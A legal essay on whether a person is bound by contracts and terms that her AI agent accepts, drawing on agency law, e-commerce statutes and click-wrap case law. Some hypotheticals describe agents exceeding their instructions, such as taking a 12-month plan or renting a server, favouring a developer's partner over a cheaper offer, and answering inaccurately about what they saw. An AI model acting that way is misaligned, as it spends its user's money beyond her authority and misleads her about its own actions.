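A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and UNCITRAL's records show no enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September covers eleven model laws, but not this one. A review of 2025 by UNCITRAL (2026) mentions enactments of three other model laws. These records may be incomplete, since the UN General Assembly invites but does not require states to report that they have used the text.

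The Model Law's provisions could still become part of national law in other ways. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL (2026) set out a plan to combine six of its electronic commerce texts, including the Model Law, into a single text. The note also describes the Commonwealth Secretariat's 2025 model law on digital trade, which builds on UNCITRAL's texts and combines them into one bill for member countries. At its July session, UNCITRAL included automated contracting in its decisions on future work.

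### Could a human have read the terms?

Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) contains a rule that the UN texts lack. A party that uses an electronic agent is normally bound by the contract's terms, whether or not it reviewed them. But a party "interacting with an electronic agent" is bound only if the terms were "capable of being reviewed by a person representing that party" before the contract was formed.

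The rule closely follows section 20 of South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, with two differences. Under section 20, the user of an electronic agent is only presumed to be bound, which may give the user a chance to prove otherwise. The section also specifies that a *natural* person must have been able to review the terms.

Both halves of the Ugandan rule apply to Maya, because she used one electronic agent and through it interacted with another, the platform's sign-up software. The wording isn't limited to a human customer at an automated shop, though the legislators probably had that case in mind. The first half is expressly subject to the second, so Maya can rely on the second.

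It probably wouldn't help her. The Act requires only that a person could have reviewed the terms, and if the platform's terms were on a public page in ordinary English, Maya could have told the agent to wait while she read them. She might reply that she had no real chance, because she didn't know which company the agent had chosen until the deal was done. But on that reading, people who send agents to automated shops would rarely be bound, and the first half of the rule would lose much of its effect.

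Maya would have a stronger case if the platform had sent its terms only to her agent, in a form that no person could see before the contract was made. The agent's ability to read them wouldn't count, because software is not a person. The Ugandan rule partly answers a question that UETA leaves open. It could also produce a different result from article 6 of the Model Law, under which terms are not invalid merely because they are in code. In Uganda, such terms would bind Maya only if somebody representing her could have reviewed them, and a court would have to decide whether a programmer's ability to do so is enough.

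The Act is less clear about what happens when the terms fail this test. The price is a term too, so a court might have to choose between cancelling the whole deal and making Maya pay a reasonable price for the hosting she had used.

### Singapore, the UK and the EU

Section 15 of Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act 2010 enacts article 12 of the Convention. The section also applies to deals within Singapore, and the Act has no general exclusion for consumers. So Maya couldn't object there merely because no human reviewed the sign-up, but section 15 has no test for whose contract it is. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about contractual mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal applied ordinary contract law to trades between two programs.

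The United Kingdom has no statutory equivalent of article 12, so English courts would rely on case law. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the operator of a car park with an automatic ticket machine made a standing offer, which the driver accepted by driving up to the entrance. The conditions on the ticket came too late to bind him. In 2021, the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that no new legislation was needed to accommodate smart legal contracts, in which code performs some or all of the obligations.

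The reasoning that applies to a business dealing through a machine extends fairly easily to a customer who does the same, and Cripps takes roughly that position. But the ticket machine in *Thornton* did what its owner had set it up to do, so the case offers little guidance on an agent that chooses a one-year commitment on its own.

Article 9 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow contracts to be made electronically. It doesn't mention software agents, and national law decides whether an agent's click counts as the user's act. Consumer law may be a bigger obstacle for the platform. Under article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader must ensure that a consumer who places a paid order online explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the order involves pressing a button, the button must make that obligation clear. If the trader doesn't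 comply, the consumer is not bound. The UK has a similar rule.

If Maya were a consumer in Germany, the platform would have to argue that when her agent pressed the button, this counted as her own acknowledgement. The platform could fairly point out that it labelled the button correctly and that she chose to delegate the purchase. But the rule exists to make sure consumers notice they are about to incur a cost, and Maya did not notice. Her instruction to spend up to $40 a month is probably the platform's best evidence that she knew she would have to pay, though it is weaker evidence that she knew she would owe the full $420.

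The European Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and academics, has drafted principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. UNCITRAL held a joint event with the institute in January 2023 while preparing the Model Law, and the two projects have a similar starting point. Under the institute's approach, a digital assistant's actions generally count as those of the consumer who uses it, and the consumer keeps the protection of consumer law. The rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them, so for now a platform in the EU would have to rely on national contract law to attribute the click to Maya.

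## Is an AI agent an agent in the eyes of agency law?

Under current American law, an AI agent does not meet the central definition of an agent, although several of the surrounding rules of agency law may still help a court decide whether the click was Maya's. The definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Agency is a fiduciary relationship between two persons that arises when one, the principal, shows a willingness to have the other, the agent, act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

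### Which elements software fails

Software is not a person. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations of its own, which corporations and governments can do but programs cannot. A comment in the Restatement classes programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and DeMott compares them to typewriters and fax machines. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) also rules out programs as agents, even when they serve as intermediaries.

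Software can't be an agent under agency law because it isn't a person, not because it lacks competence. A minor can act for an adult and make a contract that the minor could not make alone, so a 16-year-old nephew could buy Maya's hosting for her, even if the software is much better than he is at comparing hosting plans.

Assent is less clear. Maya's prompt shows her own assent, and the software can produce the outward signs of agreement, such as by printing that it will take care of the hosting. But an agent's consent matters in law because the agent takes on duties by consenting, and software can't owe duties.

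Those duties include acting loyally, staying within the authority given and following lawful instructions. A developer can train a model to do all of this, but nobody can sue the model when it doesn't. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery and spends $150. If a court finds that the agent had no authority to overspend, a human agent has to pay the extra $50, but software has no money to pay it with.

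Maya comes closest to meeting the control element, since she sets the task and can stop it. But she shares that control with the developer, who can steer the software through instructions she never sees, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out.

Unlike the software, the developer is a person, so a court could in theory treat the developer as Maya's agent and the software as the developer's tool. But the developer would need to have agreed to act for her and to owe her loyalty. Terms like OpenAI's suggest that developers have not agreed to this, because they make users responsible for what the software does.

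So Maya's software doesn't meet the definition's requirements of personhood and duty, and it probably doesn't meet the requirement of assent. A court could still apply agency law's rules on authority to her case by analogy.

### Does "host my site" cover an arbitration clause?

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to bind a principal if it "reasonably believes", from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Software probably doesn't believe anything in the legal sense. The simplest way to adapt this test is to ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from Maya's prompt.

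No prompt covers everything, but agency law has long dealt with incomplete instructions. If someone tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, the assistant has implied authority to choose one. According to a Restatement comment quoted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), it is natural to assume that the principal wants the agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". Opening a hosting account almost always requires accepting terms, so an assistant would reasonably conclude that Maya wanted the box ticked.

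It is less obvious that Maya wanted to give up her right to go to court. Courts have split over whether roofers who open packs of shingles bind homeowners to an arbitration clause on the wrapper. The Eleventh Circuit held the homeowners to the clause, while Oklahoma's highest court, according to Justia's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, held that authority to choose and install shingles did not include authority to accept it. In Maya's case, the I-agree box favours the platform because it covers the whole set of terms. Her assistant could not have accepted the price without the arbitration clause, and would have had to find another host or come back to ask her.

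Whether Maya authorised the 12-month commitment depends on facts outside her prompt, such as which other plans the platform sold. If it also sold a monthly plan for $39, the assistant didn't need to commit her to a year, and a careful assistant would have asked first. If every plan under $40 ran for a year, taking one was the only way to do what she asked. A court might also consider whether she had accepted annual plans before.

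### What has Maya shown the platform?

If the agent lacked actual authority, the platform could argue that the agent had apparent authority. To succeed, the platform must have reasonably believed that the agent was authorized, and that belief must be traceable to something Maya said or did. The agent's own statements aren't enough, however convincing.

*CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a case DeMott describes, shows how much this requirement matters. Albert Arillotta ordered old railcars by e-mail for scrap, took them apart and paid with a cheque for about $116,000 that bounced. His e-mail address ended in the domain name of Recovery Express, which had let him use its e-mail service and offices, so the seller sued that company. The seller lost because the address showed only that Arillotta had some connection to the company, not that he could buy railcars for it. The court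 reasoned that if an address were enough, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

An older case favours platforms. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that compared live singing with its recordings. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of the recitals' revenue, but he promised payment unconditionally, as was usual in the trade. The court held the company to his promise because the company had put him in a position where singers would expect him to hire on the usual terms.

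Annual plans are usual in hosting, so *Kidd* suggests that a private instruction to avoid long commitments would not have protected Maya if she had told the platform that her AI agent would be buying for her. But she told the platform nothing. It got her name and card number from the agent, which makes her case look more like *CSX*.

She might have shown more on a route like Cloudflare's, where Stripe vouches for the user's identity and the platform knows that an agent is signing up. When a user links a payment account to an agent, a seller can reasonably take that as permission to buy. The link is better evidence of permission than an e-mail address, which is mainly for sending e-mail, but it is still weak evidence of how long a contract the user would accept.

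Mik raises a more basic difficulty, which is that apparent authority assumes the other side sees two parties, an agent and somebody behind the agent. A customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply where the software is invisible or two AI agents deal with each other. Maya's platform received a completed form in her name and had no reason to think about agents.

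California's statute on ostensible agency, its term for apparent agency, has the same limit. As quoted in the California Supreme Court's *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC*, it applies when the principal, intentionally or through lack of ordinary care, causes someone "to believe another to be his agent". The platform believed it was dealing with Maya directly, not with someone else acting as Maya's agent.

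Estoppel may suit the platform better. It stops people from denying something they led someone else to rely on. The only belief the American Law Institute's version requires of the platform is that the transaction was on Maya's account, and the platform did believe that. Maya must have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. The platform must also have changed its position to its detriment.

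Giving software a stored card and no spending rules might count as careless. Even if it doesn't, Maya's position would be weaker once the first $35 charge appeared on her statement and she did nothing. But the platform's loss may be small, because setting up another hosting account costs very little. A court might also see no reason to make her pay for months of hosting that the platform had not yet supplied.

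### Does keeping the account adopt the terms?

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, stresses that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to something specific. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge.

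A person can ratify a deal without saying so, by keeping its benefit. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit while knowing that someone else incurred it for them.

Suppose the platform e-mails Maya a receipt that gives the length of the plan and links to the terms. If she reads the receipt and the terms and then keeps her website on the platform for five months, she has probably ratified the contract. She can't keep the hosting and reject the arbitration clause, because the law generally doesn't allow partial ratification. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which collects California authorities, states the rule that a principal "cannot split an agency transaction".

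If Maya never opens the receipt and notices only a $35 charge, she knows that she has hosting but not that she has it for a year, so she shouldn't be treated as having ratified the one-year commitment. The most likely case is harder. Maya reads the receipt, sees "12 months" and never clicks on the terms, so she doesn't know about the arbitration clause. But she knows that there are terms, and courts routinely bind customers to terms they haven't read. It would be odd to protect her more for ignoring a link in an email than for ignoring one on a checkout page. A court could well find that she chose not to know what the terms said.

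Not everything Maya does after the sign-up would count as ratification. DeMott discusses a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The appeal court held that this did not clearly ratify the settlement, because nothing in the fund's paperwork indicated that it would. By the same reasoning, Maya could accept compensation from the developer without adopting the hosting contract.

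Ratification can also favour the principal over the platform, because Maya could wait to see whether hosting prices fell before deciding whether to ratify the deal. American law limits this advantage by allowing the other side to withdraw before she ratifies. If the platform discovered the automated sign-up and cancelled in the first week, she could no longer ratify it.

Strictly speaking, though, Maya can't ratify the software's click if software can't be an agent. The American Law Institute describes a case about an unlawful text message in which the Ninth Circuit held that several companies could not have ratified the message because its sender was not their agent and did not claim to be.

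The obstacle probably matters less than it appears to, because using an account while knowing its terms can itself be assent. A court could therefore find that Maya made a new agreement by her own conduct. The main difference is that ratification takes effect from the sign-up, while a new agreement takes effect when she makes it. If the platform lost her files in the first week and she learned of the terms in the third, she might be able to argue that the terms didn't cover the loss.

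### Does Maya know what the model processed?

Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who buys land through her agent Bernard. Bernard learns that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell her. Isabella takes the land subject to that claim, as if she had known about it. One of DeMott's reasons for the rule is that agents may keep quiet about facts they think the principal would rather not know.

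The rule would be severe for Maya. Suppose her agent loaded the terms and the model processed every word. If the agent were a human assistant, Maya would count as having notice of the renewal clause, the arbitration clause and the ban on automated sign-ups. She could not escape the rule by proving that the agent ticked the box without opening the terms, because a human in its place would at least have had reason to know that terms existed.

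According to Mik, DeMott warned in a 2026 article on AI agents that the law could impute to developers and users knowledge of everything an AI system processed or might have inferred. DeMott also saw an advantage in imputation, which would simplify litigation because outsiders find it hard to learn what information such a system had. Mik is wary because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains, and it is difficult to extract what a neural network has stored in its weights, the numbers set by training.

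Mik's objection is strong for things that a model picked up in training. If the platform's terms were in the training data, it would be absurd to conclude that Maya had known them for years. The objection is weaker for text that the model processed during her task. A log can record which pages the agent opened and what was on them, so nobody has to examine the weights. For such text, imputation would be easier to apply to software than to people, because people forget things and lie about what they have read.

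Under the tool view, by contrast, the agent has no more knowledge to pass on to Maya than a typewriter would, so the platform has to show that Maya herself had notice or a fair chance to get it. She may still be bound by the terms, because assent to standard terms requires reasonable notice, not actual knowledge. Her lack of knowledge matters more for the ban on automated sign-ups, because a person who knowingly breaks a platform's rule is in a worse position than one who didn't know the rule existed.

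Imputed knowledge also shouldn't count towards ratification. A principal must know the material facts before adopting an unauthorised deal. An agent nearly always knows what it has just done, so if its knowledge passed automatically to the principal, this requirement would nearly always be met, even when the principal knew nothing about the deal.

### Should courts stretch the definition?

Scholars were debating whether a computer program can be a legal agent well before language models existed. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, the most comprehensive treatment of the legal questions. Chopra and White would let programs count as legal agents for contracting, mainly for the practical reason that courts need a principled way to separate the contracts that should bind a program's user from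 those that shouldn't. The rules on authority already do this for human agents.

Lauren Scholz reached a related position in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), which is mostly about companies whose algorithms choose contract terms in ways the companies can't predict. Scholz would have the law treat such an algorithm as a *constructive* agent, that is, as an agent for this purpose even though it doesn't meet the definition. A company that uses the algorithm has shown that it is willing to be held to the results.

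Anthony Bellia objected to the agency analogy in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) because agency requires both sides to consent and a program can't. Shawn Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that the analogy is unnecessary, because ordinary contract law is flexible enough to enforce people's agreement to accept whatever an algorithm produces, just as it enforces their agreement to a price that an index will set next month.

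Bayern's point works well when both sides have agreed in advance to rely on an algorithm. Maya and the platform had no such agreement, so someone must still decide what her conduct meant to the platform. Chopra and White handle that problem better, but their approach gives the platform less protection when software acts without authority. If a human agent acts without authority, the other side can usually sue the agent. With software, the platform would lose its contract with Maya and have nobody to sue in her place, except perhaps the developer.

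DeMott regards the software as a mere tool but takes a position between the two camps, suggesting that apparent authority could provide an "anchor" for liability when a person holds the tool out to others. Mik replies that this is redundant, because if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible without agency law. Mik seems right about the ordinary case, but DeMott's suggestion would be useful where a user has presented software as able to make deals, since a court could then ask what the user told the other side about the software's limits.

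Some writers use agency law without asking courts to apply it. Kolt, for example, uses it to identify problems with AI agents. An AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform has wide discretion, and the user may not know what it is doing or whose interests it serves. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but they may not work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret.

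In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl treat the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for technical ways to meet it. An interface that accepts only certain requests can limit what an agent can buy, which is often more reliable than suing afterwards. They find that computer science has no good counterpart to the duty of loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the developer has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

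These proposals could prevent many disputes, but they don't tell a judge what to do with Maya's.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

While the software does what its user wants, the choice between treating it as a tool and treating it as an agent hardly matters. The two views separate when it does something else. Suppose Maya had written "month to month only":

| What happened | If the software is a tool | If agency rules apply by analogy |
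|---|---|---|
| It took a monthly plan at $35 | Maya's contract | Maya's contract, through actual authority |
| It took a year, and the platform didn't know of her limit | Probably Maya's contract, unless the law of mistake helps her | No actual authority, so the platform needs apparent authority, estoppel or ratification |
| It took a year, and the platform had received her limit | Probably no contract for a year, since the platform could not reasonably read the click as her assent | No contract for a year, since the platform could not reasonably believe in the agent's authority |

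The middle row matters most. DeMott argued in 2006 that a malfunctioning program is like any other faulty equipment, not like an employee on a "frolic", an errand of the employee's own for which the employer isn't liable. If Maya's keyboard had stuck and typed 12 when she meant 1, the platform would have received an order for 12 months and could usually have relied on it.

The tool view makes Maya worse off than if she had sent her nephew. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists two arguments that principals typically use to escape liability: that the person was never their agent, or that the agent exceeded its authority. This view takes away both. There is a fair reason to put the risk on Maya, since the platform can't see her prompt, while she can choose a different product, set a spending cap or require approval before any purchase. But the comparison with equipment is least convincing for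 the kind of error that language models make. When a key sticks, the equipment has broken, whereas a working model can choose a hosting plan that its user would have rejected.

If Maya asks an AI agent to sort her photos and it rents a server instead, then under agency rules the rental is outside any authority she gave it. To bind her, the platform would have to point to something she did that suggested the agent had that authority. If the law treats the software strictly as a tool, she has to pay. A court that found this too harsh could avoid it without treating the software as her legal agent. Under California's rule on assent by conduct, she is bound only if she knew, or had reason to know, that the other side might infer assent from what she did. She would clearly have reason to know this if she had sent the software to buy hosting, but she may not if she asked it to sort photos, unless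 she also gave it her card.

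## Is a person bound when somebody else clicked?

People often click "I agree" for each other, and American courts have generally held the absent person to the terms. These decisions are the closest precedents for Maya's case, but they concerned arbitration clauses and clauses on where to sue, not whether the absent person owed money for an unwanted purchase. Some of the judges also cited a public policy in favour of arbitration. A platform can therefore rely on these cases more to enforce its arbitration clause than to collect its $420 bill.

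### When the job requires a click

Ranches of the West, a ranch-management company, gave its bookkeeper, Janet Christensen, the access code for its QuickBooks accounting software. Somebody accepted a new licence agreement on June 1, 2021. Christensen resigned the next month and, according to the company, kept its financial records and had put the licence in her own name. Ranches sued Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, over the lost access. When Intuit asked for arbitration, Ranches replied that Intuit couldn't show who had accepted the agreement.

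In *Ranches of the West, Inc. v. Intuit Inc* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming held that whoever installed Intuit's software for the customer had implied authority to accept its terms, including the arbitration clause, because nobody could use the software without accepting the licence. The judge relied on *Delaware River Waterfront Corp. v. Wellspring Software*, a 2022 case from Pennsylvania in which an outside contractor had installed the software and the court bound the customer for the same reason.

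A Texas case from 2009 went further, because the person who clicked worked for the seller. A UPS employee installed UPS software for a customer and accepted the licence. According to Foley & Lardner's *Company Bound by Click-Wrap License Agreement Even Though Click-Accepted by Vendor*, the court still held the customer to a clause requiring it to sue in Atlanta. The court reasoned that anyone who has installed software expects terms, that the customer had probably supervised the installation and, most importantly, that the customer had gone on to use the software. The ruling probably depends mostly on that last reason, since a seller's employee would be an unusual agent for the buyer.

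Courts have reasoned similarly about families. Georgia McGinty's daughter, a minor, used her mother's phone and Uber account to order dinner. That evening the app displayed updated terms, and somebody ticked the box accepting them and confirming that the user was at least 18. Less than three months later, both parents were seriously injured when their Uber driver ran a red light. They sued, and Uber asked for arbitration.

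In *McGinty v. Zheng* (2024), the New Jersey Appellate Division didn't decide whether the mother or the daughter had clicked, because it would have enforced the terms either way. The mother had described her daughter as "capable" and said she often ordered food, and both parents were busy packing. The court thought this supported an inference that the daughter had acted knowingly on her mother's behalf. It left the arbitrator to decide whether the daughter's age mattered.

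This reasoning is thin. The judges set out the rules on actual and apparent authority without explaining which applied, and permission to order dinner doesn't obviously include permission to give up a jury trial over a car crash. The decision is also unpublished and binds only the parties. The result was probably easier to reach because McGinty herself had accepted a version of the terms with an arbitration clause nine months earlier.

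Patel's objection that an agent's user was never at the screen doesn't help Maya much, given these cases. The ranch company may not have seen the terms either, and McGinty said she hadn't. Maya, too, could expect that her agent would have to accept terms, so a court that followed these cases would probably hold her to the arbitration clause.

The important difference is that the ranch company had chosen QuickBooks long before anybody accepted the 2021 licence, whereas Maya left the choice of host to her agent. If she had named the host herself, her case would be almost the same as the bookkeeper's. Patel argues that the more freedom an agent has to choose among merchants and products, the harder it is to treat its final click as the principal's assent to that particular deal. None of these courts faced that problem, because none of the people who clicked had been choosing among merchants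 or products.

### Tickets for friends and family

Platforms have stronger precedents in two ticket cases, which federal appeals courts decided in published opinions in 2024. In the first, Marvin Jackson's nephew accepted an arbitration agreement when he bought tickets to WrestleMania, including one for Jackson as a surprise birthday present. Jackson later sued the organiser, alleging that a pyrotechnics blast caused him to lose most of the hearing in his left ear.

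In *Jackson v. World Wrestling Entertainment, Incorporated*, Judge Ho (2024) accepted that the nephew wasn't Jackson's agent when he bought the ticket, because the purchase was a surprise that Jackson hadn't authorised or controlled. But the nephew became his agent at the stadium, when Jackson let him present the ticket on his behalf. The nephew then had implied authority to accept whatever terms the organiser required for entry.

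In the second case, Brandon Gordon bought nine tickets to a football game and kept them all on his phone. Four of his guests fell onto concrete when a railing collapsed. The trial judge refused to send them to arbitration because they hadn't known about the arbitration clause. In *Naimoli v. Pro-Football, Inc.*, Judge Niemeyer (2024) reversed that part of the ruling, holding that Gordon had apparent authority to accept the clause for his guests even if they didn't know about it. The team could reasonably assume that a man buying nine tickets was acting for the people who would use them, and the guests confirmed this by entering the stadium.

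A Florida appeals court followed both decisions a year later in *Miami Dolphins, Ltd., and South Florida Stadium LLC v. Cameron Engwiller*, a case about a woman whose mother had obtained the tickets. Judge Miller (2025) treated the daughter as having ratified her mother's acceptance by letting her mother present the ticket. Miller worried that any industry that relies on uniform ticket terms would suffer if guests could use a ticket without being bound by its conditions.

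The courts explained these results through agency, but much of the acceptance came from the guests' own conduct. Under the football team's terms, using a ticket counted as acceptance, and anyone who disagreed had to leave or stay out. Each guest walked through a gate knowing that somebody else had obtained the ticket. Maya did nothing comparable when her agent signed up. She would come closest if she later put her website on the account after learning that the agent had opened it.

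The judges also relied on the custom of buying tickets for friends. Having software open accounts is a much newer practice, but if it becomes as common, a court could apply the same reasoning.

### Borrowed logins

In cases about borrowed logins, the seller is often trying to bind somebody who used the account after the account holder accepted the terms, which is the reverse of Maya's situation. In *Motise v. America Online* (2004), for example, a man used his stepfather's AOL account. According to EFF's *Contracts*, the court treated him as a sublicensee and held him to the clause on where to sue, although he had never seen the terms.

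FindLaw's *Does an Unauthorized User of a Website Consent to Its Terms* describes a case against the travel site Expedia that is closer to Maya's. The customer, Burcham, suggested that he had used a shared office computer where somebody else was already logged in, and that this person might have clicked past the terms. The court enforced the terms against him anyway.

A man named Nicosia, who sued Amazon, had shopped through his wife's account. According to Foley & Lardner's *Second Circuit Says Post-Litigation Notice of Arbitration Clause Sufficient to Bind Plaintiff*, the trial court reasoned that someone who uses another person's account implicitly claims to be its holder and can't later deny being subject to its terms. The appeals court also held that Nicosia was bound, but it didn't need that theory because he had assented by his own conduct. Proskauer reports that he learned of the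 arbitration clause in 2014, when Amazon raised it in the lawsuit, and then made at least 27 more purchases.

The theory wouldn't fit Maya's case neatly, because it binds the person who used the login, and software used hers. The platform would have to argue that by giving the agent her details, Maya vouched for whatever it did with them.

Much depends on whether the account is new. If the agent logs into an account that Maya opened last year, she is already bound by the terms she accepted then. If updated terms appear and the agent ticks the box, her case is very similar to McGinty's, and a court would probably hold her to the update. With a new account, the platform has no earlier agreement to rely on, and the login proves only that somebody had her details.

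A login may not prove that anyone with authority to bind the customer accepted the terms. In *Honor Finance v. Spireon* (2023), an unpublished California Court of Appeal decision, a seller of GPS trackers produced a spreadsheet listing 81 acceptances of its terms by 45 users over about eight months. Honor Finance, the supposed customer, replied that the account had belonged to other businesses for most of that time and that nobody on the list had authority to bind it. It also pointed out that the seller's records included acceptances from 2020 and 2021, although Honor Finance had closed in 2018. The trial judge had refused arbitration because nobody had signed anything. The appeals court reversed because online contracts don't need a signature, and sent the case back.

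The ranch company lost a similar argument largely because it had stated in its own complaint that it bought the licence and authorised the bookkeeper to use it. Maya would be in much the same position if she admitted sending the agent to get hosting.

### Warning the other side

National Auto Lenders, a Florida company that finances car loans, was not bound by terms that its own employee had accepted. It had bought 2,450 GPS trackers to find the cars of borrowers who stopped paying. It claimed that many were defective and had caused losses of about $2.5 million. During settlement talks, the seller added a click-to-accept agreement to its tracking website that would have limited the claim. The lender's executives told staff to stay off the site and e-mailed the seller that no ordinary user had authority to accept the agreement for the company.

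The seller then merged with another firm, which posted its own agreement. The lender's lawyer rejected it in writing. About a month later, the firm posted new terms, and an employee named Ralph Long accepted them while using the site to track cars.

In *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. Syslocate, Inc* (2010), Judge Cooke held that the lender wasn't bound. SysLocate couldn't reasonably believe that Long had authority, because the lender had named the only people who did. The belief was especially unreasonable because SysLocate knew that people without authority used the site and had to accept the terms to do their work. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. SysLocate, Inc* (2011), even assuming that Long could have bound the lender to some other agreements.

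The lender had also benefited from the click, since it needed the site to track more than 1,900 cars. Cooke held that this benefit didn't amount to ratification, because the terms disappeared from the site once somebody accepted them and the executives learned of them only during the lawsuit.

Long, like the QuickBooks bookkeeper, had to click to do his job. That was the reason for finding that the bookkeeper had authority, but in Long's case it counted against the seller. The main difference is that the lender had warned the seller beforehand.

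Maya can hardly warn a company before her agent has chosen it. A business could at least tell its regular suppliers that its AI agents aren't allowed to accept new terms. With a new supplier, the agent would have to give the warning during sign-up, and an automated form may have nowhere to put it. If Maya objects as soon as she sees the receipt, she avoids ratifying the deal, but she doesn't take away any authority the agent had when it clicked. A limit she kept to herself wouldn't help either. The New Jersey Appellate Division quotes a rule that unexpressed reservations don't reduce an agent's actual authority.

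A written limit on an agent's authority can work even without a warning. In *Dickerson v. Longoria* (2010), which Niemeyer discusses, a man had given Carman Dickerson a power of attorney for health care and financial decisions. Dickerson signed an arbitration agreement while placing him in a nursing home. Maryland's highest court held that the agreement didn't bind him because the power of attorney didn't cover a decision to arbitrate. A short written list of what her agent may do might therefore protect Maya better than a loose request, which leaves more for a court to imply. That protection depends on a court applying the rules on authority to software.

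### Questioning or suing the person who clicked

When a human has clicked, the parties can ask that person what was on the screen. Gordon swore that he had never seen the football team's terms, but the team's director of ticket operations swore that Gordon would have had to click "Agree" on a window containing them. The appeals court sent this dispute back to the trial judge because Gordon's guests could be bound only if he had agreed to the terms.

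Maya's agent can't testify under oath, and if she asks the model afterwards what it saw, it may give a plausible but inaccurate answer. A complete log would be better evidence, and perhaps better than a human witness. McGinty and her husband, for example, couldn't remember whether their daughter had ordered dinner alone or with help. But a log that records only the click wouldn't show what the agent saw or what Maya had allowed it to do.

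A principal can also sue a human agent who exceeds their authority. This makes little difference among family and friends, since few people would sue a daughter or a nephew, and the courts bound the absent relatives anyway. It matters more in business, where the company could have sued the bookkeeper or the outside contractor if they had accepted terms against instructions. The courts didn't give this as a reason for binding those companies, but it makes the results easier to defend. Maya can't sue her software, so binding her would be harder to defend.

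## What counts as notice of terms when the reader is a machine?

If a court decides that the agent's click counts as Maya's, it still has to decide whether the click brought the linked terms into her contract. In US law, a website's terms can bind a customer who knew about them when agreeing to the deal, which courts call actual notice. Without actual notice, the terms bind the customer only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the customer did something that unambiguously showed assent. Courts call this inquiry notice, because it covers people who didn't look but had good reason to.

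Maya's $420 bill doesn't depend on this test, because the price and the 12-month period were on the checkout page itself.

### What a page has to look like

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the licence for free software. Visitors to the download page saw a download button, but they had to scroll down to find the only mention of the licence. The court reasoned that a reasonably prudent user wouldn't have known there were terms to look for.

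The same court held a customer, Spencer Meyer, to Uber's arbitration clause in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). He had registered on his phone. The payment screen had little on it, and a sentence below the buttons said that by creating an account he agreed to the terms. The link to the terms was blue and underlined, and he could see it without scrolling.

Most recent cases in California start from the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). The notice, in tiny grey type, read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" and appeared above a button labelled "This is correct, Continue!" The link to the terms was underlined but in the same grey. The court found that users would probably miss the notice, and that even those who saw it had no way to know that pressing the button would count as agreeing.

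The Ninth Circuit has since applied both halves of this test strictly. On the first of the three ClassPass screens that Katherine Chabolla went through, the notice was below a button for signing up through Facebook, so someone signing up by email had little reason to read that far. On the second, the notice stated that the user agreed "by signing up", but the only button was labelled "Continue". On the third, "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button labelled "Redeem now" and below a question about gift cards, so a customer might have thought the button was for redeeming one. The majority held that the three faulty notices together did not amount to a proper one.

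In the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), customers paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question and found themselves enrolled in a subscription at $46 to $60 a month. Two versions of the site's payment page failed because the notice was small and wasn't directly above or below the button. Later versions had a pre-ticked box, so customers only had to press "Connect now". These failed because nothing on the page explained that pressing the button meant agreeing. The judges added that the result might have been different if customers had ticked the box themselves.

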